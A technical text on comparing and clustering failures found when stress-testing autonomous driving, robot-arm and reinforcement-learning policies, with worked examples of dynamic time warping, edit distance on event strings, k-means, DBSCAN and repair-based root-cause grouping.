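Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, resample trajectories to a common length. They cut each path into n consecutive segments, replace each segment with its centroid (the average of its points), and average the distances between matching centroids:

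D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) Σ ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖

where c₁ⁱ and c₂ⁱ are the centroids of the i-th segments. They introduced the distance because their search kept returning to one kind of failure, in which the leading car stopped well before a pedestrian crossing and a pedestrian then walked too close to it. With the distance in its reward, the search earned more for failures unlike those it had already found.

Resampling discards speed, so a slow drive and a fast one along the same path have nearly the same centroids. It also shrinks the effect of short events. If a rollout of 300 steps has ten segments, each centroid averages 30 steps. A one-metre swerve that lasts five steps moves one centroid by about 17 cm and adds under 2 cm to D. Driving the whole route 10 cm further left adds 10 cm to D, so this harmless offset counts about six times as much as the swerve.

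Padding and resampling cannot restore information that the chosen signal leaves out. Biagiola and Tonella chose torso height because it determines whether the humanoid has fallen, but it contains little information about why the humanoid fell. A body that topples like a stiff pole loses height in the same way whether it falls forwards, backwards or sideways. In the study by Bartlett and colleagues, a typical run on the humanoid found only one distinct failure. The signal may not be the reason, since those runs usually found only one or two failures in total.

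### Dynamic time warping

*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) pairs up the steps of two rollouts so that the total difference between paired steps is as small as possible. Step 10 of one rollout need not be paired with step 10 of the other. *The DOPE Distance is SIC* (2022) gives the rules for a valid pairing. The pairing must start with the first steps of both series and end with their last steps, and each new pair must move forward by one step in one series or in both. A step can therefore be paired with several steps of the other series, but the order never reverses.

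For series x and y, let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of pairing the first i steps of x with the first j steps of y. Then

D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

with D(0, 0) = 0 and every other entry in row 0 or column 0 set to infinity. The last entry in the table is the DTW distance. For signals with several numbers per step, the Euclidean distance replaces |xᵢ − yⱼ|.

Suppose two cars each run into the vehicle ahead. The gap in metres is 4, 2, 0 for the first car and 4, 4, 3, 0 for the second, which stays 4 metres behind for one step before closing in. The table of D has the first car's gaps down the side and the second car's along the top.

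| | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **0** | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

For example, the entry for 2 and 3 is 1, which is their difference of 1 plus the smallest of the three neighbouring entries above and to the left (0, 1 and 2). The DTW distance is the bottom-right entry, also 1. Tracing the route with the smallest total back from there pairs the first car's 4 with both of the second car's 4s, its 2 with the 3, and its 0 with the 0. If the tester padded the first series to 4, 2, 0, 0 and added up the differences step by step, the distance would be 5.

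DTW ignores differences in pace. A car that closes in at half the speed, with gaps of 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, has a DTW distance of 0 from the first car, although it hits the vehicle ahead much more gently. *Application and development of advanced mathematical tools for population and time series* (2025), a work on pulsar astronomy, notes that a DTW distance of zero doesn't imply identical series. If impact speed matters, the tester can add speed to the signal at each step.

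Additional signals need to be encoded with some care. *UAV-Flow Colosseo* (2025) applies DTW to drone flights and describes each point by three position coordinates and the cosines of roll, yaw and pitch. The cosine of an angle equals the cosine of its negative, so a drone that banks 30° to the left gets the same roll value as one that banks 30° to the right. Adding the sines would distinguish the two banks.

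Steps can also be paired too freely, so that one step of a series matches a long stretch of the other. A *warping window* prevents this by limiting how far apart in time two paired steps may be. The best-known windows are the Sakoe-Chiba band, which allows the same gap throughout, and the Itakura parallelogram, which is narrow at both ends. *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind* (2021) argues that these long matches are not always a defect, because its authors could not get the best alignment of their series without them. The same may hold for failures. If one arm hesitates above a mug for 40 steps and another doesn't, matching the whole pause to a single step is correct unless the hesitation is part of the failure. A window also fails on rollouts of very different lengths. Tan and colleagues note that no valid pairing exists if the window is smaller than the difference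 in length.

DTW can violate the triangle inequality. *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* gives an example with the series [1], [1, 2] and [1, 2, 2]. The distance is 1 from the first to the second and 0 from the second to the third, but 2 from the first to the third. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) found no violations among triples of white-noise series, but 20% of random-walk triples violated the inequality under the version of DTW given above. Vehicle positions drift as random walks do, so driving failures may violate it too.

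Computing time is rarely a problem when the number of failures is modest. Comparing every pair among 200 failures of 300 steps each means filling in 19,900 tables of 90,000 entries, or about 1.8 billion entries, which compiled code can do in well under a minute.

Some studies use DTW to compare each flight with a reference instead of comparing failures with one another. *A Stochastic Compound Failure Model for Testing Resilience of Autonomous Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2023) measures the distance between an aircraft's paths with and without actuator failures. A low distance means the autopilot held its course well. This distance can measure how severe a failure is, but it can't show that two failures are alike, because an aircraft that veers left and one that veers right can be equally far from the reference.

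### The last few steps

Most of a failed trajectory is normal operation. If a car drives for 290 steps and crashes in the next ten, any distance that adds up differences over all 300 steps depends mainly on the part where nothing went wrong. Software testers have a similar problem when they compare failing tests by the program parts they execute. *Improving Test Distance for Failure Clustering with Hypergraph Modelling* (2021) argues for giving more weight to parts that only failing tests execute. Keeping only the last steps before a crash is a cruder way to emphasize the part of a trajectory where the failure happens.

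*Dynasto*, which tests highway driving with one other car, removes near-duplicate failures by comparing the last eight steps of each collision trajectory. At each step it records three numbers, the normalised relative position and speeds of the two cars, which gives 24 numbers per failure. Two failures count as the same if the Euclidean distance between their lists of numbers is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using about 100 scenarios that they had sorted by hand into similar and distinct ones.

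This representation avoids two of the problems with whole trajectories. The lists all have the same length if every rollout lasts at least eight steps, so they need no padding. Because positions are relative, the same collision 100 metres further along the road gives the same numbers.

The eight-step window leaves out everything that happened before it. Rollouts in *Dynasto* last at most 40 steps, so eight steps cover at least a fifth of each. A car whose own actions left it boxed in, twelve steps before the crash, gets the same list as one that reached that position through no fault of its own. The window should be set in seconds, since eight steps may be several seconds in one simulator and less than half a second in another.

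Comparing trajectories as lists of positions and speeds exaggerates small geometric differences. *Dynasto* gives the example of two cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane just ahead, with slightly different sideways offsets. A human observer would consider them the same event, but their lists can look distinct. *Dynasto* therefore uses this list only to remove near-duplicates and uses a different representation to find failure modes.

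The method also needs a clear moment of failure. A collision provides one, but a robot arm that fails to lift a mug may continue until time runs out. Its last eight steps then show an empty gripper in the air, long after the mistake. The tester has to choose another anchor, such as the moment when the fingers close.

### The final state alone

Reducing the window to one step leaves only the final state. Mazouni and colleagues use final states as a second measure of variety because, unlike behaviour features, they don't require the tester to decide what counts as behaviour. The final-state measure exposed the lunar lander's repeated crashes on one edge.

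Comparing only final states ignores how each failure came about. A car resting against a barrier may have skidded, steered too late or swerved to avoid someone. The comparison also exaggerates differences that arise after the failure, such as how far a dropped mug rolls before the rollout stops. A state that combines metres, radians and metres per second also needs the same scaling as scenario parameters do.

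The result also depends on when the simulator stops, because the final state describes the impact if the simulator stops at the first contact, and the aftermath if it runs for another two seconds.

### Hand-chosen features on a grid

A tester who knows the task can choose a few numbers that describe how the policy behaved, then divide their ranges into cells and treat failures in the same cell as alike. Mazouni and colleagues use two numbers per task and a grid of 50 × 50 cells. For a taxi that moves around a grid of squares, the numbers are how many actions it took to pick up the passenger and how many more to drop them off. For a two-legged walker, they are its distance from the goal and the angle of its body, each averaged over the rollout.

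Averaging a trajectory discards the order of events and hides brief ones. Suppose a walker stays upright for 490 steps and then pitches forward by 60° for the last ten. Its average pitch angle is 1.2°. If the grid divides 180° into 50 cells, each cell is 3.6° wide, so this fall can share a cell with one in which the walker pitched backward. The choice of cell then depends almost entirely on how the walker moved before it fell, which may be useful.

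Features tied to a particular moment are more precise, but that moment may never occur. For example, a lunar lander's position and vertical speed at first touchdown are undefined if it never touches the ground. If the lander leaves the screen, Mazouni and colleagues use the last values observed. The two features therefore describe a landing in some failures and a departure in others, which a tester may prefer to group separately.

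A grid can put two nearly identical trajectories in different cells if they fall on either side of an edge, just as rounding can separate nearly identical scenarios. The choice of features matters more, because a defect that affects neither feature does not show up in the grid.

*BehAVExplor*, a testing tool for driving systems, automatically extracts features of the car's behaviour over time and groups similar behaviour into abstract states without labelled examples. It keeps a test for further variation if the test triggers new behaviour. This removes the need to choose two numbers in advance, but a tester has to watch some of the drives to learn what a state means.

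### Strings of named events

People usually describe a crash as a sequence of events, such as "the other car cut in, braked, and was hit from behind". *Dynasto*'s second representation follows this form. Logical rules check each step of a failed rollout for events and assign a code:

| Code | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the events below |
| 1 | The tested car changes lane into the other car beside it |
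| 2 | The tested car cuts in ahead of the other car |
| 3 | The tested car leaves the lane in front of the other car |
| 4 | The other car changes lane into the tested car beside it |
| 5 | The other car leaves the lane ahead of the tested car |
| 6 | The other car cuts in ahead of the tested car |
| 7 | The other car brakes ahead in the same lane |
| 8 | The other car brakes ahead in a different lane |
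| 999 | Collision |

One of *Dynasto*'s examples is the string 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999, in which the other car cuts in, then brakes, and the tested car hits it. *Dynasto* compares strings by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. The codes are only labels, so replacing a 6 with a 7 adds the same distance as replacing it with 999.

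The calculation resembles that of DTW. If E(i, j) is the distance between the first i codes of one string and the first j codes of the other, then

E(i, j) = min{ E(i−1, j) + 1, E(i, j−1) + 1, E(i−1, j−1) + s }

where s is 0 if the i-th and j-th codes match and 1 if they don't. An empty string is at distance j from a string of j codes. Unlike DTW, which can match one step to many for free if their values agree, edit distance charges 1 for every extra code.

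Suppose a second collision unfolds in the same way but faster, with the string 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 999. The cheapest alignment is:

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 999 |
| Second string | – | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | – | 7 | 999 |
| Edit | delete | | | | | | delete | | |

The distance is 2, and it can't be smaller because the strings differ in length by two.

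In a third collision, the other car was in the lane from the start and never cut in, which gives the string 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999. This differs from the first string by one substitution, so its edit distance from the first is 1. By this measure, the third collision is closer to the first than the second is, even though the second has the same events as the first at a different pace.

This happens because the string has one code per step, so waiting and sustained braking take up many places while a cut-in takes up one. A tester can avoid it by deleting the zeros and merging repeated codes. The first two strings then both become 6, 7, 999, so the distance between them is 0. The third becomes 7, 999, at distance 1 from both. But a touch of the brakes and a long stop now look the same. *Dynasto* leaves the strings uncompressed, but it tuned the grouping against about 100 scenarios that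 the researchers had labelled in seven groups. That check would reveal the problem only if the labelled set contained such cases.

A second weakness is that *Dynasto* records events in the same step as the sum of their codes, which can be ambiguous. It argues that there is no ambiguity because codes 0 to 6 exclude one another, but codes 7 and 8 can occur alongside them, and 1 + 7 = 8. If the tested car moved sideways into the other car just as that car braked in the same lane, the sum would be the code for braking in a different lane. Giving every combination its own label avoids this.

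Event strings don't record magnitudes, such as how hard the other car braked or how much room it left. They also omit any event that has no code, and *Dynasto*'s list has none for braking by the tested car. A tested car that braked too late and one that never braked therefore get the same string if the other car did the same things, although the first may have a slow planner and the second a planner that never registered the other car.

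Comparing trajectories as strings of events exaggerates differences near a detection threshold. If the rule for braking requires a deceleration of 2 m/s², a car that slows at 1.9 m/s² and one that slows at 2.1 m/s² produce different strings. The counting rule therefore includes the events and their thresholds as well as the distance.

### A slipped grasp and a missed grasp

For example, two of a robot arm's most common failures look almost the same from a distance but need different fixes. In a *missed grasp*, the fingers close without holding the object. In a *grasp slip*, they hold it, but it slides out during the lift. A missed grasp may call for better vision or positioning, and a slip for a firmer grip or a better contact point.

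Suppose an arm produces three failures on the mug shelf:

- In slip 1, the mug stands at 4 cm. The fingers close on it and raise it 3 cm, then it slides out and lands upright in the same place. The arm completes the lift with an empty gripper.
- In slip 2, the same thing happens with the mug at 20 cm.
- In the miss, the mug is again at 4 cm, but the fingers close 3 cm short of it and the arm completes the lift with an empty gripper.

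A tester looking for failure modes would want the two slips to be close together and the miss to be further away.

| Representation | Slip 1 and slip 2 | Slip 1 and the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper path, measured along the shelf | 16 cm | 3 cm |
| Final gripper position, measured along the shelf | 16 cm | 3 cm |
| Gripper path, relative to where the mug started | 0 cm | 3 cm |
| Two features: highest point the mug reached, and gap between fingers and mug at closing | 0 cm | 4.2 cm |
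| Event string | 0 edits | 2 edits |

The first two rows pair slip 1 with the miss because both happened at the same part of the shelf. DTW on the same path wouldn't help, since the paths differ in location, not timing. Adding the mug's final position wouldn't help either, because the mug ends where it started in all three rollouts.

Measuring relative to the mug puts the pairs in the right order, but only because of the geometry of these examples. A slip in which the fingers held the mug 3 cm higher would be as far from slip 1 as the miss is. The two features work better because one of them records whether the mug left the shelf. Slip 1 has the values 3 cm and 0 cm, and the miss has 0 cm and 3 cm, so the distance between them is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 cm. Even so, a mug that slipped 10 cm above the shelf would be 7 cm from slip 1, which is farther than the miss.

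The event string for each slip is "reach, close, contact, lift, contact lost", and the string for the miss is "reach, close, lift". Turning one into the other takes two edits, however high the mug rose. This method needs a reliable contact signal. A simulator can supply one directly, but a real robot must infer contact from finger position, motor current or touch sensors. If the contact detector misses a brief touch, the slip gets the same string as the miss.

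## Grouping similar failures

A distance compares only two failures at a time, so counting distinct failures requires grouping them. Testers comparing search methods usually start with *pooled clustering*, which combines the failures of all the methods into one list and groups similar ones. Biagiola and Tonella did this with ten search techniques in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, scoring every technique against the same groups. In the mug example, the pooled list has twelve failures. Method A, the optimiser, failed at 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 12.0 and 12.2 cm, and Method B, random sampling, failed at 4.4, 12.1, 20.0 and 26.0 cm.

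### Linking every pair within a threshold

The simplest rule measures the distance between every pair of failures and links each pair that is closer than a threshold. Failures that are connected by links, directly or through other failures, form one group. Statisticians call this single-linkage clustering. The threshold is its only setting, and it has a large effect on the counts:

| Threshold (cm) | Groups in the pooled list | Groups A reached | Groups B reached |
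|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A is ahead at a threshold of 0.05 cm, B is ahead at 0.5 cm, and they tie at 8 cm. The threshold doesn't need to be chosen precisely in this example, because any value between 0.2 and 6 cm gives the same result as 0.5 cm.

With a threshold of exactly 0.2 cm, however, software that links pairs up to and including that distance apart would give A six groups instead of two. Computers store most decimals approximately, so 4.2 − 4.0 comes out slightly above 0.2 and 4.6 − 4.4 slightly below, and the software would link only some of A's neighbouring failures. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025) mentions the same rare case, a distance exactly equal to the threshold, for an algorithm described below. Choosing a threshold between the possible distances avoids the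 problem.

The main weakness of linking is *chaining*. With a threshold of 0.5 cm, the failures at 4.0 and 5.0 cm belong to one group although they are 1 cm apart, because the failures between them form a chain. Optimisers tend to produce such chains because they move in small steps. Suppose A had also failed every 0.4 cm from 5.4 to 11.8 cm. These 17 extra failures would connect the group at 4–5 cm to the group at 12 cm, so A's count would fall from 2 to 1. B's count would also fall, from 4 to 3, although B's failures had not changed.

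If the policy fails everywhere from 4 to 12.2 cm, one group is a fair description of the region. But the arm may clip the rim at one end and knock the handle at the other, and a tester counting failure modes would then want two groups. Complete linkage, which merges two groups only if their farthest members are close, prevents long chains but cuts a continuous region at arbitrary points.

Some testers set the threshold as a fraction of the largest distance in the data. *Learning from the Test* (2026) looks for starting states from which a second policy does better than the tested one, and calls these optimality bugs. It compares the tested policy's trajectories by dynamic time warping and repeatedly merges the closest groups until one remains. It then undoes every merge above a chosen fraction of the largest merge distance. The table gives the average number of groups over five runs.

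| Fraction | Cart and pole | Mountain car | Acrobot | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100.2 | 4.2 | 279.0 | 1,029.8 | 1,505.6 |
| 0.20 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 130.6 | 93.8 | 1,111.2 |
| 0.30 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 445.2 |

The mountain car, which must build up speed to climb a hill, has three or four patterns at every setting. For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the number of patterns drops elevenfold as the setting rises from 0.10 to 0.20, so a count at a single setting would mean little.

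A relative threshold is also risky for comparing methods if the tester groups each method's failures separately. With single linkage, A's largest merge distance is 7 cm, so a fraction of 0.10 gives a threshold of 0.7 cm and two groups. If A had missed the two failures at 12 cm, its largest merge distance would be 0.2 cm and the threshold would be 0.02 cm. The remaining six failures would then form six groups, so A would score higher despite finding fewer failures. Pooling all the methods' failures before grouping avoids this because the methods share one threshold.

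### Keeping only failures far from those already kept

Under another rule, the tester goes through the failures one at a time, keeping the first and then each later one that is farther than the threshold from every failure already kept. The count is the number of failures kept. The tester can apply this rule while the search is still running, and it needs fewer comparisons than linking because the tester compares each new failure only with the kept ones.

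With a 0.5 cm threshold, this rule keeps A's failures at 4.0, 4.6 and 12.0 cm, so A scores 3. It keeps all four of B's failures, so B scores 4. The rule can't form chains, but it splits A's first block in two because no failure in that block lies within 0.5 cm of all the others.

The result can depend on the order in which the tester goes through the failures. At a threshold of 0.7 cm, A scores 3 if the tester starts with the failure at 4.0 cm, because the one at 4.8 cm is then far enough away to keep. If the tester starts with 4.4 cm, A scores 2, because every other failure in the block is within 0.6 cm of it. Distances that break the triangle inequality make this worse. For example, the series [1], [1, 2] and [1, 2, 2] break it under dynamic time warping. At a threshold of 1.5, the tester keeps two of them when starting with [1] but only one when starting with [1, 2].

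Order matters most if the tester pools the failures and credits each kept failure to the method that found it. At 0.5 cm, processing A's failures first gives 3 for A and 2 for B, while processing B's first gives 1 for A and 4 for B. A better procedure uses the pooled list only to choose the kept failures. It then assigns every failure to the nearest kept one and credits a method with each kept failure that has at least one of that method's failures assigned to it. Both orders then give 3 for A and 4 for B.

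### Fixing the number of groups with k-means

In *k-means*, the tester chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm finds the groups. It starts with k centres, often placed at random, and assigns each failure to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of the failures assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Different starting centres can give different groups, so Biagiola and Tonella ran the clustering ten times and averaged the scores.

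Because k-means computes averages, it needs every failure as a list of numbers of the same length, which is one reason testers pad trajectories with zeros. It can't work directly with edit distances between event strings. It also tends to produce compact, rounded groups. If an arm fails along a curved band of mug positions and handle angles, k-means will split the band into several groups.

The algorithm always returns k groups, whether or not the data contain that many. With k = 3, it would split six failures within one centimetre into three kinds. Testers therefore often choose k with the *silhouette score*, which measures how well each failure fits its group:

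s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}

Here a(i) is the average distance from failure i to the other members of its group, and b(i) is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a failure alone in its group scores 0 by convention. The tester tries several values of k and compares the average score over all failures for each one.

In the pooled mug example with k = 3, the groups are the failures at 4–5 cm, those at 12 cm, and the pair at 20 and 26 cm. The failure at 4.4 cm is on average 0.3 cm from the others in its group and 7.7 cm from those in the next group, so it scores (7.7 − 0.3)/7.7 = 0.96. The failure at 20 cm is 6 cm from the other failure in its group and on average 7.9 cm from those at 12 cm, so it scores 0.24.

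| k | Average silhouette | Groups A reached | Groups B reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 3 | 4 |

The silhouette is highest at k = 3, which groups the failures at 20 and 26 cm as one kind although they are 6 cm apart. Each would score 0 in a cluster of its own, but together they score 0.24 and 0.57. This disadvantages methods that find isolated failures, as random sampling often does. The silhouette is also undefined for k = 1, so a tester who relies on it can never conclude that all the failures are alike.

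A limit on the number of groups can distort the count too. *DISEIL* (2026), a method for training robots from demonstrations, regroups the policy's failures in every training round into two to six groups. Over 308 rounds, its adaptive rule chose three groups most often (26.3%), but it chose each of the other numbers in at least 14% of rounds. If fewer than four failures remain, *DISEIL* counts each one as its own group. Three identical failures therefore make three groups, and adding a fourth could reduce the number to two.

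### What the choice of k means for INDAGO-Nexus

Biagiola and Tonella added a condition to the silhouette method when they tested INDAGO. Starting from k = 2, they accepted a larger k only if its silhouette was at least 20% higher than the best so far, to ignore random fluctuations. Bartlett and colleagues used the same condition in 2025 to evaluate INDAGO-Nexus, which extends INDAGO by also rewarding a scenario for differing from those already selected.

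Bartlett and colleagues grouped the padded and compressed trajectories with k-means and counted each group that contained a failure as one unique failure. The table gives medians over 50 runs, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the runs) in brackets.

| Task | INDAGO-Nexus | INDAGO |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 7 (2.75) | 5 (2) |
| Driving | 5.5 (6) | 3 (3) |
| Humanoid | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |

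On the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found more unique failures than INDAGO but fewer failures in total (a median of 10 against 14.5). The version in the table picks a compromise between likelihood of failure and variety. Versions that picked the scenario most likely to fail found only 3 or 4 unique failures on this task, fewer than INDAGO.

The 20% condition favours small values of k. Because a silhouette can't exceed 1, no larger k can qualify if k = 2 scores above 0.83. This may have happened when Biagiola and Tonella grouped the parking set-ups. One technique's 13 failures all fell in one group, which made up 50% of the groups, so there were probably only two. With so few groups, random search covered 55% of them with an average of one failure per run, the same coverage that INDAGO's genetic algorithm reached with an average of 27.

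With this condition, a small change in the data can also change k. In the mug example, the silhouette rises from 0.71 at k = 2 to 0.86 at k = 3, a gain of 22%, so the tester accepts three groups. If B's last failure were at 27 cm instead of 26 cm, the gain would be 19.8% and the tester would keep two groups. A's score would then fall from 2 to 1, and B's from 3 to 2.

Bartlett and colleagues don't report k or state whether they pooled the two tools' failures, but their parking results suggest that they grouped failures from many runs together and that a low k didn't cap the scores of 7 and 5. If ten failures filled all of seven groups, their evenness score would be at least 90%. The median was 62%, which would fit about 17 to 21 groups, most of them empty in any one run. This estimate is rough because the medians need not come from the same run. The scores also describe only one level of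 detail, and a finer or coarser grouping could widen or close the gap between them. Xu and colleagues avoid depending on a single k by repeating their comparison for every k from 2 to 40.

The driving result is less secure. The interquartile range for INDAGO-Nexus is 6, larger than its median of 5.5. At least a quarter of its runs had evenness scores of 20% or below, and another quarter scored about 80% or above. The runs may really have differed that much, but large changes in k between runs would produce the same pattern.

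### Density-based clustering and its outliers

DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, finds groups wherever failures are crowded together. Its two settings are a distance, ε, and a minimum number of failures, MinPts. It works in four steps:

1. For each failure, count the failures within ε, including itself. If there are at least MinPts, it is a core failure.
2. Put core failures that lie within ε of each other in the same group, along with any that connect to them through other core failures.
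3. Add each remaining failure that lies within ε of a core failure to that failure's group.
4. Label all the others as outliers.

With DBSCAN, the tester doesn't have to choose the number of groups, and the groups can have any shape. If MinPts is 1, every failure is a core failure and it gives the same groups as linking. A higher MinPts makes chains harder to form, because a thin trail of failures may contain no core failures.

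How the tester treats outliers can change the result of the comparison. With ε = 0.5 cm and MinPts = 3, the pooled mug example has one group at 4–5 cm, one at 12 cm, and outliers at 20 and 26 cm. If the tester discards the outliers, A and B both score 2. If each outlier counts as its own group, B scores 4. Discarding outliers after grouping each method's failures separately distorts the scores even more. A scores 1, because its two failures at 12 cm are too few to form a group without B's, and B scores 0. Discarding outliers would also remove many of the isolated, point-shaped failures that Lin and colleagues found away from the hard areas of their control tasks.

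A single ε also suits only one density. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* notes that DBSCAN struggles when some neighbourhoods are much more crowded than others. This is common when failures from an optimiser and a random sampler are pooled. An ε small enough to separate two failure modes in the optimiser's dense region may cause DBSCAN to label all the random sampler's failures as outliers.

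HDBSCAN addresses this by trying all values of ε and keeping the groups that persist over a wide range of them. Its main setting is the minimum group size. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* applies it to ordinary traffic scenes. With a minimum size of 5, it found 1,724 groups and left 36.9% of the scenes unassigned. This setting had the best silhouette, 0.57. However, the researchers computed the silhouette only on assigned scenes, so leaving out difficult scenes could only raise the score. They chose a minimum size of 25 instead, with a silhouette of 0.38, because the number of groups was closer to the 69 combinations of labels in their data.

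### DBSCAN on driving violations

Almanee, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *SCENORITA*, used DBSCAN to remove duplicate violations by Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They had also tried k-means, but its groups were of poor quality. For a collision, they recorded eight features at the first moment of contact:

- the car's position, speed and heading
- the side of the car that was hit
- the other road user's type, size, speed and heading

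For speeding, unsafe lane changes, fast acceleration and hard braking, they recorded the car's position, speed and heading, and the violation's duration and severity.

The study compared three ways of generating scenarios. One evolves every property of the other road users, such as speed and route. Another mostly swaps whole road users between scenarios, and the third generates scenarios at random. The table gives averages over five repetitions, summed over three maps.

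| | Evolves all properties | Mostly swaps road users | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violations | 1,368 | 1,258 | 1,225 |
| After removing duplicates | 1,026 | 831 | 826 |
| Share removed | 25% | 33.94% | 32.57% |
| Collisions | 411 | 328 | 305 |
| After removing duplicates | 386 | 246 | 264 |
| Share removed | 6.08% | 25.00% | 13.44% |

The full version of SCENORITA leads with or without duplicates, and removing them widens its lead. The swapping version finds more collisions than random generation but fewer distinct ones, so random generation takes second place in collisions once duplicates are removed.

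Almanee and colleagues set ε automatically and give the computing time per experiment, which suggests that they grouped each experiment separately. If so, ε could differ between the three versions, which could account for some of the difference in the shares removed. They don't explain how they treated outliers, but they must have counted them as distinct violations or set MinPts to 1, because 411 collisions can form 386 groups only if at least 361 of the collisions are alone in their groups.

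The features used for grouping may also explain why only a small share of collisions was removed. Because they include the car's position on the map, the same mistake at two junctions can count as two violations. Three of the researchers checked the groups by hand in 18 of the 45 experiments, comparing the same features and replaying the scenarios. That check can reveal different violations in one group, but it is less likely to reveal one kind of violation spread over many groups.

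Density-based clustering can also group failures that a tester would want to separate. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023), in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, simulated a car turning at a junction while another car crossed. They compared the tested car's trajectories by dynamic time warping, converted the distances into coordinates and ran DBSCAN. It put collisions caused by the tested car and collisions caused by the other car in a single group. The simulator stopped at each crash, and the shortened trajectories set crashes apart from the other rollouts regardless of which car caused them.

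In a separate experiment with a pedestrian, Schütt and colleagues grouped about 400 rollouts. They found two groups when they compared the rollouts by the distance between the car and the pedestrian over time, and three when they compared the same rollouts by an estimate of the worst-case time to a collision.

### Nearest-neighbour graphs

*Dynasto* groups failures into modes using a graph instead of a threshold. It connects each failure to its k most similar failures and gives each connection a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the edit distance between their event strings. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups, looking for a division with high *modularity*, meaning that the connections inside groups have more total weight than they would if the connections were placed at random.

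*Dynasto* uses Leiden clustering instead of DBSCAN or HDBSCAN because Leiden assigns every failure to a group, which leaves no outliers to inspect by hand, and because it has few settings. The main setting is the number of neighbours, and increasing it generally produces fewer, larger groups.

Assigning every failure to a group can merge isolated failures with unrelated ones, because an isolated failure still has nearest neighbours, however far away they are. In the mug example with three neighbours each, the failure at 26 cm connects to the one at 20 cm and to two at about 12 cm. The division with the highest modularity puts all the failures at 12, 20 and 26 cm in one group and splits the dense block at 4–5 cm in two. A scores 3 and B scores 2, even though A found less of the shelf's failures. Twelve failures are far fewer than the algorithm is meant for, but a rare failure in a larger set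 can be absorbed into a big group in the same way.

### Fixed grid cells

The cells of a grid over scenario parameters or behaviour features can also serve as groups. If the tester fixes the grid before the search, the groups don't depend on which failures the methods find. Failures found by one method then can't merge or split another's groups, so pooled and separate counting give the same result.

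The count depends mainly on the width of the cells, but the position of their borders matters too. With 2 cm cells starting at zero, A reaches two cells and B reaches four. Shifting the grid by 1 cm puts a border at 5.0 cm, which raises A's count to three and leaves B's at four.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Five intervals per parameter give 625 cells for the four parameters of the cart and pole, and almost ten million for ten parameters. *Learning from the Test* counts bugs this way, using five intervals per dimension of the starting state, except for the mountain car, where it uses 100 because the task is simpler. The 3,752 bugs in the mountain car fell into 58 cells. For Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot with a much larger starting state, 1,543 bugs fell into 1,508 cells, so grouping barely reduced the count.

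## Labelling failures by root cause

Distance measures and clustering group failures that look alike, but those failures can have different root causes. A robot arm may close its gripper beside a mug because the distance estimate from its camera was wrong or because its motors responded late, and the two trajectories could be nearly identical.

### The repair test

Two failures share a root cause if one repair removes both. To apply this test, the team repairs one defect, reruns every failed scenario with everything else unchanged, and groups the scenarios that now pass.

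The test works well for coding errors. Suppose one line of an arm's software treats a shelf height in inches as if it were in centimetres. If correcting that line makes a failure disappear in a deterministic simulator, the failure must have depended on the error, because nothing else in the program changed. Software testers use known fixes like this to check automatic methods for grouping crashes.

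The repair has to be narrow. Replacing the whole controller or greatly slowing the arm might remove every failure, but neither would show that the failures had one cause. The team should look for the smallest change that removes a failure, then check that scenarios that passed before still pass.

Some failures need two defects at once. Suppose glare shifts the arm's estimate of the mug's position by a centimetre, and a weak grip drops any mug held off-centre. Some mugs fall only because of the combination, so repairing either defect prevents the fall. These failures share one repair with failures caused by glare alone and another with failures caused by the weak grip alone, but those two kinds share no repair with each other. The groups therefore overlap, and the team needs a rule for handling this, such as counting a failure under every defect whose repair removes it.

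In other cases no single repair is enough. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, gives an invented example of a robot driving at 1 m/s towards a person 2 m away, which fails if it comes within 0.3 m. The robot detects the person, but an internal signal, the suppressor, blocks the brakes. Switching off the suppressor doesn't prevent the failure, because the policy's speed control then counteracts the brakes. The robot settles at 0.5 m/s and comes too close after 3.3 seconds instead of 1.7. A team that tried one repair at a time would find no cause. Ko still counts the suppressor as a cause, because switching it off does prevent the failure if the speed control stays idle, as it was in the original run.

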